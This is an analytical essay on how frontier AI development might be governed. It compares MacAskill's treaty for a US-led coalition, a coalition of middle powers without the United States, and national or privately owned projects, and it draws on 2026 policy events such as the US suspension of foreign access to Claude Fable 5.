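MacAskill's treaty text lists nine kinds of major decision that members would make by supermajority vote. Three concern the AI itself: constraints on the model specification, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights. Two more are which company to hire and whether to give a company the intellectual property. The others are whether to refuse an applicant, whether a non-member is in good standing, amendments to the treaty, and enforcement of the organisation's agreements.

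The constraints on the specification are probably the most valuable item for the allies. MacAskill's example is a rule that the AI must not be loyal to any single country or person. But no other part of the specification needs a supermajority. The United States, with its simple majority, could apparently write the rest, including how the AI should behave in cases that the constraints do not clearly settle.

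The other countries could not vote to enforce the agreement against the United States, because enforcement needs two thirds of the votes and they can never hold more than 48%. The supermajority lets allies block an American proposal if they have the founder-consent rule, but it does not let them compel the United States to act. Any physical means of stopping the project, such as the shutdown switches MacAskill proposes, would have to work without such a vote.

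The list does not include pausing. Much of the case for a coalition rests on its ability to slow down at dangerous moments, yet whether to continue a training run would be an ordinary decision unless the responsible scaling policy said otherwise. The allies could delay the deployment of a finished model, but whether they could stop the project from using it internally for AI research depends on what "deploy" means. During an intelligence explosion, internal use could matter far more than any public release.

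MacAskill does not say who decides which decisions are major. Suppose the members have approved a model for civilian use and the United States wants to give a modified version to its armed forces. The allies call this a new deployment, but the United States calls it an update. If the board settles the dispute by simple majority, the United States wins. An independent court could decide instead, though it might be slow.

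The members could also let any four founders declare a decision major, since four are enough to block a major decision. This would protect the allies if the United States labelled a major decision routine to avoid a block, but they could abuse the power by holding up routine work in exchange for concessions. The United States would probably resist, because the freedom to run the project day to day is one of the main things the treaty offers it.

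### What would the United States gain?

MacAskill recognises that the project must serve American interests and that Americans must see it that way. Under his proposal, the United States would largely control a monopoly on AGI development. Forethought argued in its 2025 report that the original Intelsat brought the United States major benefits compared with acting alone, and MacAskill hopes an AGI project could too.

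One benefit is sharing the cost, but the United States would pay a larger share of the cost than it received of the profits. Suppose the project had to raise $1 trillion. Countries in good standing would get their 10% of the shares free, so the remaining shareholders would pay for everything. If they paid in proportion to their shares, the United States would contribute about $578 billion and receive 52% of the profits. If it built AGI alone, it would pay the full $1 trillion and keep all the profits. Sharing the cost therefore helps mainly if the United States cannot raise the money or does not want to bear the risk. American firms already plan to invest most of that sum in 2026 alone, so a shortage of money is not the most obvious problem.

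Talent might matter more, because foreign researchers could become reluctant to help build AGI if it would leave the United States wholly dominant. MacAskill thinks an international project would also attract more of the best American researchers, who might not want to work for their own government, and that they would accept strict security more willingly there. He adds that these benefits could be particularly large under a president who was unpopular with AI researchers.

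Chip supply is the benefit the other founders are best placed to provide. They could give the United States priority access to advanced chips, help to persuade ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC to expand production, and withhold supplies from countries not in good standing. MacAskill also counts the additional checks on power as a benefit to the United States. These checks may well benefit its citizens, but they would restrain the president, who has to sign the treaty.

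MacAskill then lists threats that allies could make if the United States refused. They could withhold chipmaking equipment, offer it to China, stop their citizens from working on American AI projects or close their markets to American AI. They could start a rival project, as European countries did when they created Airbus to compete with Boeing. Some countries might threaten cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres. He accepts that much of this is very unlikely today, but argues that governments would behave very differently if they believed AGI was close and that they might lose all power over their own future. He adds that the threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would keep control of most decisions under the treaty.

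That last point seems too optimistic. The treaty would leave the US government with much control, but it would require American companies to give up independent frontier training in the restricted areas, and these companies have a lot of influence in Washington. MacAskill himself doubts that the United States would accept shutdown switches in foreign hands. An open confrontation would also badly hurt allies that rely on American military protection. The allies' most credible threat is probably to withhold equipment, since this requires no violence and few other countries could replace what they supply.

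The prospects for a joint project depend heavily on how important American leaders think AI will be. If they expect it to matter about as much as electricity or the internet, sharing costs is a relatively strong argument for joining, and extreme threats from allies are hard to imagine. If they expect an intelligence explosion, MacAskill thinks they would accept much larger costs and such threats would become more plausible. He considers a joint project more likely in the second case, but thinks leaders are less likely to hold that view.

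Since first writing the note, he has become more hesitant about whether a joint project is desirable. In Forethought's newsletter, he says he now thinks it more likely that a software-only intelligence explosion would be fairly muted, and that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. If he is right, the project is less needed, and governments are less likely to be frightened into agreeing to it.

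A leader who expects an intelligence explosion could also decide against sharing control, contrary to what MacAskill hopes. If the winner takes everything and the United States is ahead, sharing control may look like giving away what the country would otherwise win.

### American policy in 2026

President Trump said in November that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence" (quoted by Frudd, 2026, in *Bessent*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same week that the United States must stay ahead.

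The administration has offered its allies American technology but no share in controlling it. At a summit in India in February, its delegation rejected global governance of AI and promised allies "sovereign AI technologies", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In November the leaders of the United States, Australia, India and Japan endorsed a joint "Super Intelligence Accelerator". The accelerator's purpose is to fund access, deployment and technical assistance across the Indo-Pacific, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Quad Leaders’ Summit Joint Press Release* (2026), so it will not develop frontier models.

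Republic World's *Trump Oultines 4 Quad Outcomes* reports that Trump put spending on access to trusted AI at more than $85 million, less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of a trillion-dollar training run. Trump also said he wanted the technology "dominated by nations that share our values". That sounds like a coalition, but nothing in the announcement gives those nations a vote.

The supply-chain declaration that the United States and nine partners signed in November is more relevant to MacAskill's bargain. VOA reports that the signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology and to protect infrastructure such as ports and energy networks. The United States is therefore getting, without sharing control, some of the supply security that MacAskill offers as a reason to share it.

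Four of his other eight founders signed: the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Australia. So did India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which suggests that Washington chooses partners for what they can supply and does not insist on democracy. The Netherlands and Germany, two of the countries that matter most for chipmaking, did not sign, so they could still ask for something in return. A declaration also does not guarantee deliveries.

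At home the administration has relied on voluntary measures. An executive order in June encouraged developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to new models 30 days before release. The period was 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

The White House accord of September fits the same pattern. It creates no new law, no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Under Intelsat for AGI, by contrast, the same companies would need international approval for their largest training runs.

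Trump has shown no interest in slowing AI development. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), an iDNES.cz report on the administration's meeting with AI companies in early December, notes that he does not share experts' fears of losing control of AI and says that nobody can slow its development. He created the Super Intelligence Force in October to keep America in the lead. MacAskill also wants a lead, but mostly to make a pause possible.

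The administration has been more willing to talk to China than this might suggest. In September the two governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). At their November meeting in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. Frudd reports that Trump also said both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", although he would oppose rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value.

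EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global rules on the same trip. The two positions are compatible if he prefers limited deals between the two leading powers to an organisation in which smaller countries vote. Even the limited deals are fragile. A planned system for the two countries to warn each other about serious AI incidents was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA, and the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the leaders met.

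None of this rules out a change of policy after a serious accident or under another president, and MacAskill wrote the draft for such a moment. But a formal treaty would need both a willing president and the consent of two thirds of the Senate. Starting with a smaller commitment might help. Belfield, who also proposes a US-led partnership of allies and companies, would begin with a pilot project, increase investment depending on the results, and only later bring in the remaining AI projects. The United States could then test the arrangement before asking its leading companies to give up their independence.

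The allies have a simpler reason to join. If the United States builds AGI alone, they may have no say in how it is used, and at worst could lose control of their own affairs. They would get better terms by organising before Washington was ready to negotiate. If they pooled enough chips, money and researchers to be taken seriously, they would also have the beginnings of their own AGI project.

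## The case for a coalition without the United States

Abecassis and colleagues consider it unsafe to depend on either American or Chinese systems, so their bridge-powers blueprint of November 2025 proposes that mid-sized economies build frontier models together. They write more about frontier AI in general than about AGI, though they think human-level AI is plausible in the near future.

### Dependency or weakness

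On their account, a country that cannot build frontier models has two bad options. The first is to adopt foreign systems and become dependent on them. The state that controls those systems could then copy sensitive data, degrade the service or cut it off, keep the best capabilities for itself, or demand trade concessions. Governments would be more exposed than companies, because a company can change its supplier, but citizens cannot opt out of a tax office or health service that runs on a foreign model.

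Alternatively, the country can limit its use of foreign AI and stay independent. It then risks falling behind the states with frontier AI in productivity, science and military power. The gap could widen quickly if AI speeds up AI research.

Abecassis and colleagues compare four strategies. They adapted the comparison from the Public AI Network's "An Airbus for AI" and added an assessment of their own proposal. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service, whereas anyone can download the weights of an open one.

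| Strategy | Close to the frontier? | Protects sovereignty? | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy access to closed models | Several months behind, and suppliers can restrict access | No | Cheap at first, but dependence is costly |
| Adopt open models | More than six months behind | Partly | Yes |
| Support national companies | Behind, with fragmented efforts | Partly, and may need foreign owners | No |
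| Multinational partnership | Achievable | Yes | Yes, because members share costs |

The comparison favours the partnership partly because the first three rows describe what countries already do, with its known flaws, while the last describes a plan on the assumption that it works. The case against open models is also weaker than the table suggests. Elsewhere, the paper puts the lag at only three months for some open models and some capabilities, and accepts that such models may be adequate for many commercial purposes.

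Their stronger argument is that if open models became capable enough to help people make weapons, security agencies would press developers to stop releasing them. Countries that relied on open models would then be left with old versions while closed models kept improving.

### Pooling chips, researchers and data

In October 2025 the United States had computing power equivalent to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to the data that Abecassis and colleagues use. China had 231,000. The other six G7 countries had 79,000 between them, so the United States had nearly fourteen times as much as they did.

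The paper predicts that Europe will gain ground. Germany's JUPITER has 24,000 AI chips, and the European Union plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 each by 2027. Half a million chips would be a serious start, but according to the paper's notes, they would in practice be American, and the plan assumes that American companies will keep selling them. The partnership would therefore depend on American hardware at first, even though it is meant to end dependence on American models. An export ban would do less damage once the data centres were full, since installed chips keep working, but those chips would become outdated as competitors bought newer ones.

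#### What it would cost

In 2025, a leading training run cost about $480 million and a leading cluster of chips about $3 billion. Abecassis and colleagues assume that the cost of a run grows 2.4-fold each year and the cost of a cluster 1.9-fold. By 2028, a run would cost $6.6 billion and a cluster $20.6 billion. The European Union has committed more than €20 billion to AI computing, roughly enough for one such cluster.

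These figures are for a single run and a single cluster, and the cost of a run excludes researchers' pay. Leading companies may undertake several such projects a year. The paper also reports much higher forecasts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected training runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, while the paper projects $1.15 billion for that year.

The partnership looks small next to what American firms planned to invest in 2026. The five firms in the Brookings estimate expected to invest more than $700 billion, enough to buy about 34 of the clusters projected for 2028. Some of that money has nothing to do with AI, and much of the rest pays for serving customers, which a partnership that only trained models would not have to match. Even so, Europe's entire commitment is roughly 3% of what these firms expected to invest that year.

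If run costs kept growing 2.4-fold a year, the largest run would cost about $38 billion in 2030, far less than the $1 trillion MacAskill expects by the end of the decade. A group of rich countries could stay in the competition for years at the lower cost, but at the higher one they might catch up briefly and then have to drop out.

Abecassis and colleagues reply that the partnership would not need to match American spending. It could look for better algorithms and concentrate on reliability, which banks, hospitals and governments need before they can use AI widely. They cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek and France's Mistral as having come close to the frontier for less money. Mistral has since become a poor example. In June 2026 Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said it had "fallen far behind" over the previous two years, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks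 sovereignty debate across Europe*.

#### Who the 87 researchers are

Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. They infer that bridge powers could "call home" many of them with good salaries, enough compute and an inspiring purpose.

The count comes from Google Scholar profiles tagged "machine learning". It includes people who left their country of birth decades ago and now work for American companies, as well as people from countries that might never join. Citations also reflect only published work, while the leading developers keep much of what they know about training models secret, as the authors note. The figure shows that American AI depends heavily on foreigners, but not how many of them would move.

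Data is the least contentious of the three resources. Most of the text used to train frontier models is already public, so members would mainly share the cost of cleaning it and hiring experts to label examples. They could also contribute data that their governments and industries hold.

### How the partnership would be run

Under the blueprint, the project would have a few core facilities, fewer than it has members, so that enough good researchers worked in the same place. Members could contribute money, computing power, data or staff and receive licensing rights in proportion. Appointed leaders would run the project under the members' oversight, with enough freedom to avoid slow decisions by consensus. The founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them. The blueprint names no member states and proposes no division of votes.

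This leaves out much of what MacAskill tried to settle, including who would control the model specification and when the members would renegotiate the rules. No bridge power is as dominant as the United States, so the votes might be easier to divide, but it might be harder to decide which countries get the few core facilities.

Abecassis and colleagues also argue that a partnership would be less likely than a single state to withhold its technology from everyone else, because members with different interests would struggle to agree on a complete ban. Seven months after they published the blueprint, the United States showed that a single government could impose such a ban quickly.

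### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 was the public version of Anthropic's most advanced model, Mythos 5, with extra safeguards against misuse. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it would have to disable both models for all customers to comply. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company could not block only foreign nationals at such short notice. Its older models remained available.

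The government feared that users could get around Fable's safeguards and obtain the hacking abilities of Mythos. Amazon had reported a way to do this, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen turned up only minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

#### The legal ground

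The Commerce Department used two powers to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when an export might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers knew of no precedent for using the powers this way.

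It was also doubtful that letting customers abroad use a model counted as exporting it, since they receive its answers but never its weights. Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over such access.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's likely defence that giving access to a model amounts to releasing its technology, because foreign developers can copy some of the model's abilities by training their own model on its answers. The essay finds this a considerable stretch, because the same regulations do not treat a program's source code as released just because someone might laboriously reverse-engineer it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

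#### What it meant for allies

On 26 June the government exempted some "trusted partners", and Anthropic said the approved users of Mythos were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Four days later Commerce lifted the controls altogether. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos remained limited to approved organisations, according to The American Conservative's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models*. The White House had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners.

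Allied governments had reason to feel secure because, less than two weeks before the order, Anthropic had announced that it was extending Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries (Winter-Levy et al., 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*). Al Carns, a British member of parliament who had just resigned as armed forces minister, complained that British researchers, companies and hospitals had been using or testing Fable when a foreign government turned it off (Antena 3, *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*). The European Commission's spokesperson said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners".

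In *The Moonshot*, the policy writer Anton Leicht (2026) argued that Washington used export controls because they were the quickest way to deal with a domestic cybersecurity problem, not to pressure its allies, and that nobody seriously considered the effects abroad. The licensing procedure makes this easy to believe. According to S&P Global, Under Secretary Kessler, who oversees export controls, said that such a letter needs no formal approval from the State, Defense or Energy departments.

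An ally can negotiate with a government that wants something from it, but it has little to offer a government that acted without considering it. However, the suspension lasted less than three weeks and also affected American customers, who had their own reasons to want it lifted. A future order might spare American customers if developers learn to separate users by nationality.

The episode confirmed that the blueprint's authors were right about dependency. It did nothing to make their alternative cheaper.

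### Would enough countries join, and stay?

Leicht usually argues against middle powers trying to match the AI frontier. He thinks their best policy is still to secure access to American AI and make the United States depend on them in return. In *The Moonshot*, he asks what a serious attempt to match the frontier would require if that policy failed. He accepts that some people will read the answer as a plan and others as proof that the idea is absurd.

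Governments would have to pay for most of the project, because the middle powers' capital markets are too shallow. They would also have to withstand American pressure, which could extend to trade and military protection. The United States could undermine the coalition by luring away a single member. It could offer Britain, for example, large data centres and an exemption from export controls, and Britain's departure might unsettle the others.

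For this reason Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably take part. He thinks the core would likely be the European Union, Canada and Australia, with an open invitation to the other three. This group would have ASML, Europe's industrial base and good sites for data centres. It would lack much of the British talent and the Japanese and Korean chip suppliers that make a larger coalition attractive. It would also have no frontier laboratory, as Leicht says of Europe.

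Britain, Japan and South Korea all signed the American supply-chain declaration of November, which supports his doubts. Australia signed it too, which suggests that he may be too optimistic even about his core group.

Leicht's remedy is for members to commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance, so that they would lose a lot by leaving. That would make the project more credible in Washington but harder for parliaments to accept, because they would have to give up control of large sums before knowing whether the project worked.

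European researchers disagreed about whether Europe should try to compete. According to The Decoder, Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", with joint investment in models, chips and efficient computing. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models such as Mythos. He would secure access to them through contracts tied to investment in data centres, backed by credible trade threats. Geiping pointed to shortages that money cannot fix quickly, including those of large data centres and electricity.

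A joint model would also need customers. In Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, Francesca Musiani of France's National Centre for Scientific Research says most European businesses still put performance and productivity ahead of sovereignty. If they kept buying American models whenever these were better, taxpayers would have to cover the shortfall in revenue. Governments could require their own agencies to use the joint model, which would protect essential services but bring in much less revenue than sales to businesses would.

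### When a joint model would be worth having

According to the Carnegie paper, the right strategy depends on how fast frontier AI improves and on the "frontier premium" (the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives). Combining fast or slow progress with a large or small gap gives the paper's four scenarios: Chokepoint World, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Adopt for Advantage.

Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large gap. A few companies have systems that others can't easily copy, the United States keeps its lead in chips, and security agencies restrict the best models. This is the closest to the world that worries MacAskill, and the one in which middle powers would most want their own frontier model.

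They would also find one hardest to build in that world, because the leaders would be moving quickly, the secrets would be well protected, and Washington would have the motive and the means to withhold chips. Winter-Levy and his co-authors suggest that the best option for some middle powers may be to hold a position in the supply chain that the United States cannot do without. They consider such leverage valuable in almost every scenario.

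If the gap is small, open models might give countries most of what they need at far lower cost. A joint project therefore makes most sense when the gap is large but progress is slow enough for the partnership to close it. Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful about the other cases, arguing that the investment would be worthwhile even if the partnership never reached the frontier, because members would still have data centres, trained staff and better public services. However, a country could get many of these benefits from a much less ambitious programme.

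### What governments have agreed to

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Singapore, the European Union and 19 other countries supported it, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. They want mandatory testing before companies release advanced models, independent evaluations, common standards, and systems for reporting serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could verify compliance and convene governments when AI crosses certain thresholds.

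The statement is not binding and does not create the institution, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) explains. It also proposes no joint development. The signatories are not a coalition of democracies, since they include the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan as well as Australia, Canada and Germany. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, and Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施* reports that Japan and India were also absent.

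Britain, France and Japan were among the nine governments that signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* in November (Government.nl, 2026). The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository for non-sensitive findings. This could give middle powers some independent knowledge of what American models can do, which would help them in negotiations, but it would not give them a model of their own.

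Canada has come closest to endorsing joint development. In October its AI minister, Evan Solomon, called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern secure, democratic technology, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). "Build" could mean anything from shared data centres to a frontier model.

In *Speech by FM Elina Valtonen at Chatham House, London*, Finland's foreign minister compared computing power to the emergency stocks her country keeps, and said that securing it "has nothing to do with the race for frontier AI". France, Germany and the European Commission had a more ambitious plan for a publicly supported Frontier AI Initiative, due to start in early 2026. CFG, a European think tank, described it as the world's best-funded non-profit AI initiative and wanted it to develop more reliable models. Its founders were European,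 so it would still have been much narrower than the coalition of democracies Leicht has in mind.

### Rival developer or bargaining bloc?

Abecassis and colleagues want both, and they think a partnership could strengthen its members' bargaining position without leading the field. There is good reason to agree, because even an inferior joint model would reduce what the allies lose if Washington cut off their access. Suppose access to the best American models is worth 100 to the allies, and the open models they would otherwise use are worth 60. Washington can then threaten them with a loss of 40. With a joint model worth 85, they would lose only 15.

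The benefit disappears if the American models improve much faster than the joint one, or if Washington cuts off the chips before the partnership has enough. A bloc that bargained only with trade, data centres and chipmaking equipment would be cheaper and could start sooner, but it would have no alternative if the talks failed. The governments that have signed declarations so far have not even agreed to bargain as a group.

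The closer the project came to the leading developers, the more it could add to racing. A partnership two years behind would put little pressure on American developers, but one close behind would shorten the time they could pause without losing their lead. If the United States were a year ahead of China but only three months ahead of the partnership, it might feel able to pause for three months at most. Abecassis and colleagues encourage haste by warning that time to catch up is running out, and their blueprint contains no limits on dangerous capabilities like those in MacAskill's treaty. They hope that a responsible project would attract the best researchers and push others to behave better, but a company that feared losing its lead might respond by taking less care over safety.

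A successful partnership would also preserve a check on American power that a US-led coalition would weaken. Friendly governments with advanced AI of their own could make it harder for any American leader or company to dominate everyone else. The members could reduce the drawbacks of this check by offering, in their founding agreement, to stop frontier training if the United States accepted the same verified limits, although the offer would carry little weight until they had a project worth stopping.

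## The case for one country or private companies

Many people who expect AGI to matter enormously would still not want a coalition of governments to build it. Some would prefer a single government, so that someone is clearly in charge. Others would leave it to several regulated companies, because they do not want any single organisation to hold that much power.

### One government in command

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) explain how the United States could run a national superintelligence project. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals and researchers at the leading AI companies. They worry a great deal about theft because they think China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer, which would leave the United States with no real lead until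 it secures them. They cite some public cases, such as a former Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, but the broader claim rests on anonymous interviews that readers cannot check.

A national project would have a single chain of command, which Harris and Harris would model partly on the one for nuclear weapons. Operators could make a narrow set of urgent decisions themselves. Larger decisions would go to people who answer to voters, and several of them might have to approve independently. They could halt development after a serious breach, or if the technical evidence suggested that nobody could control the system. If the project went badly wrong, voters would know which government to remove, whereas the nine governments in a coalition could blame each other.

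Secrecy would also be simpler in one country, with one set of laws and one system for vetting staff, but two things reduce this advantage. Harris and Harris think official security clearances take far too long for such a project and would use private background checks instead. Five of the nine founding countries MacAskill proposes already share secrets through the Five Eyes, so most of the extra work would involve the other four.

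The claim that a national project would be fast is harder to defend. Most of the energy, defence and national security specialists whom Harris and Harris consulted, some of them inside government, doubted that the government could run the project well day to day. Harris and Harris would therefore limit the government to high-level supervision and monitoring security, control and the chain of command, while companies did the engineering and private investors paid for much of it. MacAskill's coalition would also hire companies, so engineers might work at about the same pace under either arrangement. A national project would save time mainly on decisions that the coalition's members would have to make together.

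The members might never agree on some matters. Harris and Harris want the project to disrupt Chinese AI development through offensive operations, and accept that this could lead to escalation. Germany and New Zealand seem very unlikely to approve such operations. People who consider the operations necessary will see this as a drawback of a coalition, while those who fear a war over AI will see it as an advantage.

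Voters and legislators can hold an elected government accountable only for what they know about. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and Vice President Harry Truman did not learn of it until President Roosevelt died. Harris and Harris call for as much transparency as possible, but they also want the AGI project to limit who has information about major decisions. They concede that a political appointee on a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history.

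Other supporters of public ownership care less about beating China. Ackerman objects to leaving oligarchs in control of what he regards as a weapon of mass destruction. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories if they fail in the financial markets. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of the large AI companies, according to R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

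The United States may never choose between these plans. *Soft Nationalization* forecasts that the government will gradually gain control over AI developers, using one policy lever after another as security worries grow, without merging the developers into a single project. The government could then take control before anyone had designed a chain of command.

### Several companies under regulation

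Forethought published *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) before it published MacAskill's treaty. In the earlier paper, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared a single Western project with several. Their best guess was that centralising would be "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, though they were very uncertain. Hadshar and MacAskill later wrote the argument for a coalition. The two positions are compatible, since a coalition could be the best kind of single project even if several projects would be better still.

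A merger would end the race between American companies, which tempts each of them to neglect safety. Hadshar and Davidson think regulation could also remove much of that temptation. Competitors also have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research and offer safer products to customers who can tell the difference.

Merging the American developers might lengthen the American lead over China by pooling their chips. But China might respond by merging its own developers, or by trying to hold the Americans back, for instance by blockading Taiwan. American leaders who had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it politically harder to stop at the crucial moment, and the main purpose of the lead in MacAskill's plan is to let them stop then.

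Some people reply that rising costs will leave only one developer anyway. Hadshar and Davidson answer that two developers can survive if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. If training costs $100 billion and the market is worth $250 billion, two companies that split the market equally would each take in $125 billion and still make a profit.

Adam Thierer, who wrote the R Street Institute piece, makes a broader case for competition. He argues that firms discover which ideas work by trying different ones, whereas officials who owned AI companies would have to decide which firms and technical approaches to support. He would deal with AI's harms through broad taxes and general regulation. His case for competition is good if AI is an ordinary industry, but much weaker for systems that could set off an intelligence explosion, because rapid discovery is part of the danger.

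Hadshar and Davidson conclude that the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. For example, a central project could train and test the basic models, then let many companies adapt them and compete to sell them. Companies could instead keep training their own models but need a central body's approval before building anything significantly more capable. Governments could also make the leading developer sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model (effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips). That would keep any one company from pulling too far ahead but leave the leader less time to pause.

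### Open Global Investment

If American companies build AGI, other countries will have little say unless they can buy shares in them. Bostrom's Open Global Investment model would let their citizens, funds and governments do so. Even rivals of the United States could invest, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country. Bostrom hopes that powerful people everywhere would then have a personal reason to protect the companies instead of seizing or sabotaging them.

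Shareholders might not have equal influence. In Bostrom's example, three classes of shares carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If a company issued a million shares in the hypothetical proportions below, the owners of 0.1% of the shares would have over a third of the votes.

| Class | Votes per share | Shares issued | Part of the profits | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 900,000 | 90% | 31% |
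| B | 10 | 99,000 | 9.9% | 34% |
| C | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 35% |

Bostrom would prefer to spread both profits and votes widely. But he also suggests that class C shares could go to founders, and that companies could restrict classes B and C to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI.

The law of the host country, most likely the United States, would govern the company. The American government could block a product, insist on vetting staff or shut down the development of more advanced models. In return, it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. Foreign governments would receive profits and votes, and could regulate the company's products at home. If the company had a legally defined public mission, they could sue it in American courts for neglecting it. As a last resort, they could seize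 the company's data centres on their territory.

Shares would not give foreign shareholders a right to use the AI. Bostrom accepts that the host country might restrict sales of the best systems abroad. A large British stake in Anthropic would not have kept Claude Fable 5 available in British hospitals when Washington suspended foreign access to it in June. Bostrom also admits that the chance to invest is not enough, at present, to make US rivals abandon their own projects. The host would also collect most of the tax on the company's profits, which is one reason other governments might prefer an organization like Intelsat.

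His legal argument for shares is that American law protects property better than it protects international agreements. In 1943 and 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to cooperate on atomic energy during and after the war, but Congress cut Britain off in 1946. Congress can override even a ratified treaty by passing a later statute. But when the government takes property, the Constitution requires it to pay just compensation, and foreign owners can sue for that compensation.

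But compensation is paid in money. One of Bostrom's own examples of a broken treaty is the seizure of the Black Hills from the Sioux in the 1870s. The Supreme Court awarded the Sioux $100 million in 1980, and the fund has since grown to around $2 billion. They have refused it because they want the land. A government that bought AGI shares to influence superintelligence would have a similar complaint if it received money instead.

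Bostrom also argues that shares would be fairer than a national project. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to almost 1, when one person owns everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership worldwide. If Americans owned AGI in equal parts and nobody else owned any, it would be 0.96. The same method gives about 0.91 for a project that belonged equally to all the citizens of MacAskill's nine founding countries, so on this measure shares have no clear advantage over a coalition. (MacAskill's actual division, with most of the equity going to the United States, would be less equal than that among the founders, though he also sets some aside for other countries.)

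One reader of Bostrom's paper, who had turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic, objected that the model would legitimise a huge windfall for founders and early investors who had made the world more dangerous. A reply noted that the model allows progressive taxation, such as an extra ten percentage points on incomes above $1 trillion. Such a tax would reduce the windfall but would not change the founders' voting power.

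Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one AGI company or several. The model is a way of dividing ownership, and governments could combine it with either a monopoly or competition.

### Slower decisions

In Forethought's design note, MacAskill worries that bureaucracy could make a project so incompetent that it loses control of its AI. Older joint programmes give some reason for concern. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, belongs to the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. In 2024 its managers postponed full fusion operation from 2035 to 2039 and put the additional cost at about €5 billion. Seven European countries ordered the A400M military transport plane together in 2003. The first arrived in 2013, about four years late, after the governments had agreed to contribute another €3.5 billion.

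National projects overrun too, so it is hard to tell how much of this to blame on joint control. Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, an American particle accelerator, in 1993 after its estimated cost had more than doubled. CERN's member states later finished another particle accelerator of the same kind, the Large Hadron Collider.

ITER's members also build many of its parts in their own factories and ship them to France, where they have to fit together. Intelsat for AGI would hire one or a few companies to do the whole job, and the United States could settle most questions by itself. The A400M is a closer comparison because the governments hired a single main contractor. But they pressed the contractor to choose a European engine, and problems with that engine contributed to the delay. Members of a coalition might press for data centres or chip orders in the same way.

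Even short delays could matter in AI. If the project were a year ahead and four major decisions each took six weeks longer than they would in a national project, it would lose nearly half its lead. MacAskill's reply is to require a supermajority for only a few decisions. Most of these concern whether to go ahead with something, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, so disagreement would usually mean waiting. Supporters of a coalition may welcome that, but waiting would be harmful if the model were urgently needed, for example to repair software that a rival's AI had learned to attack.
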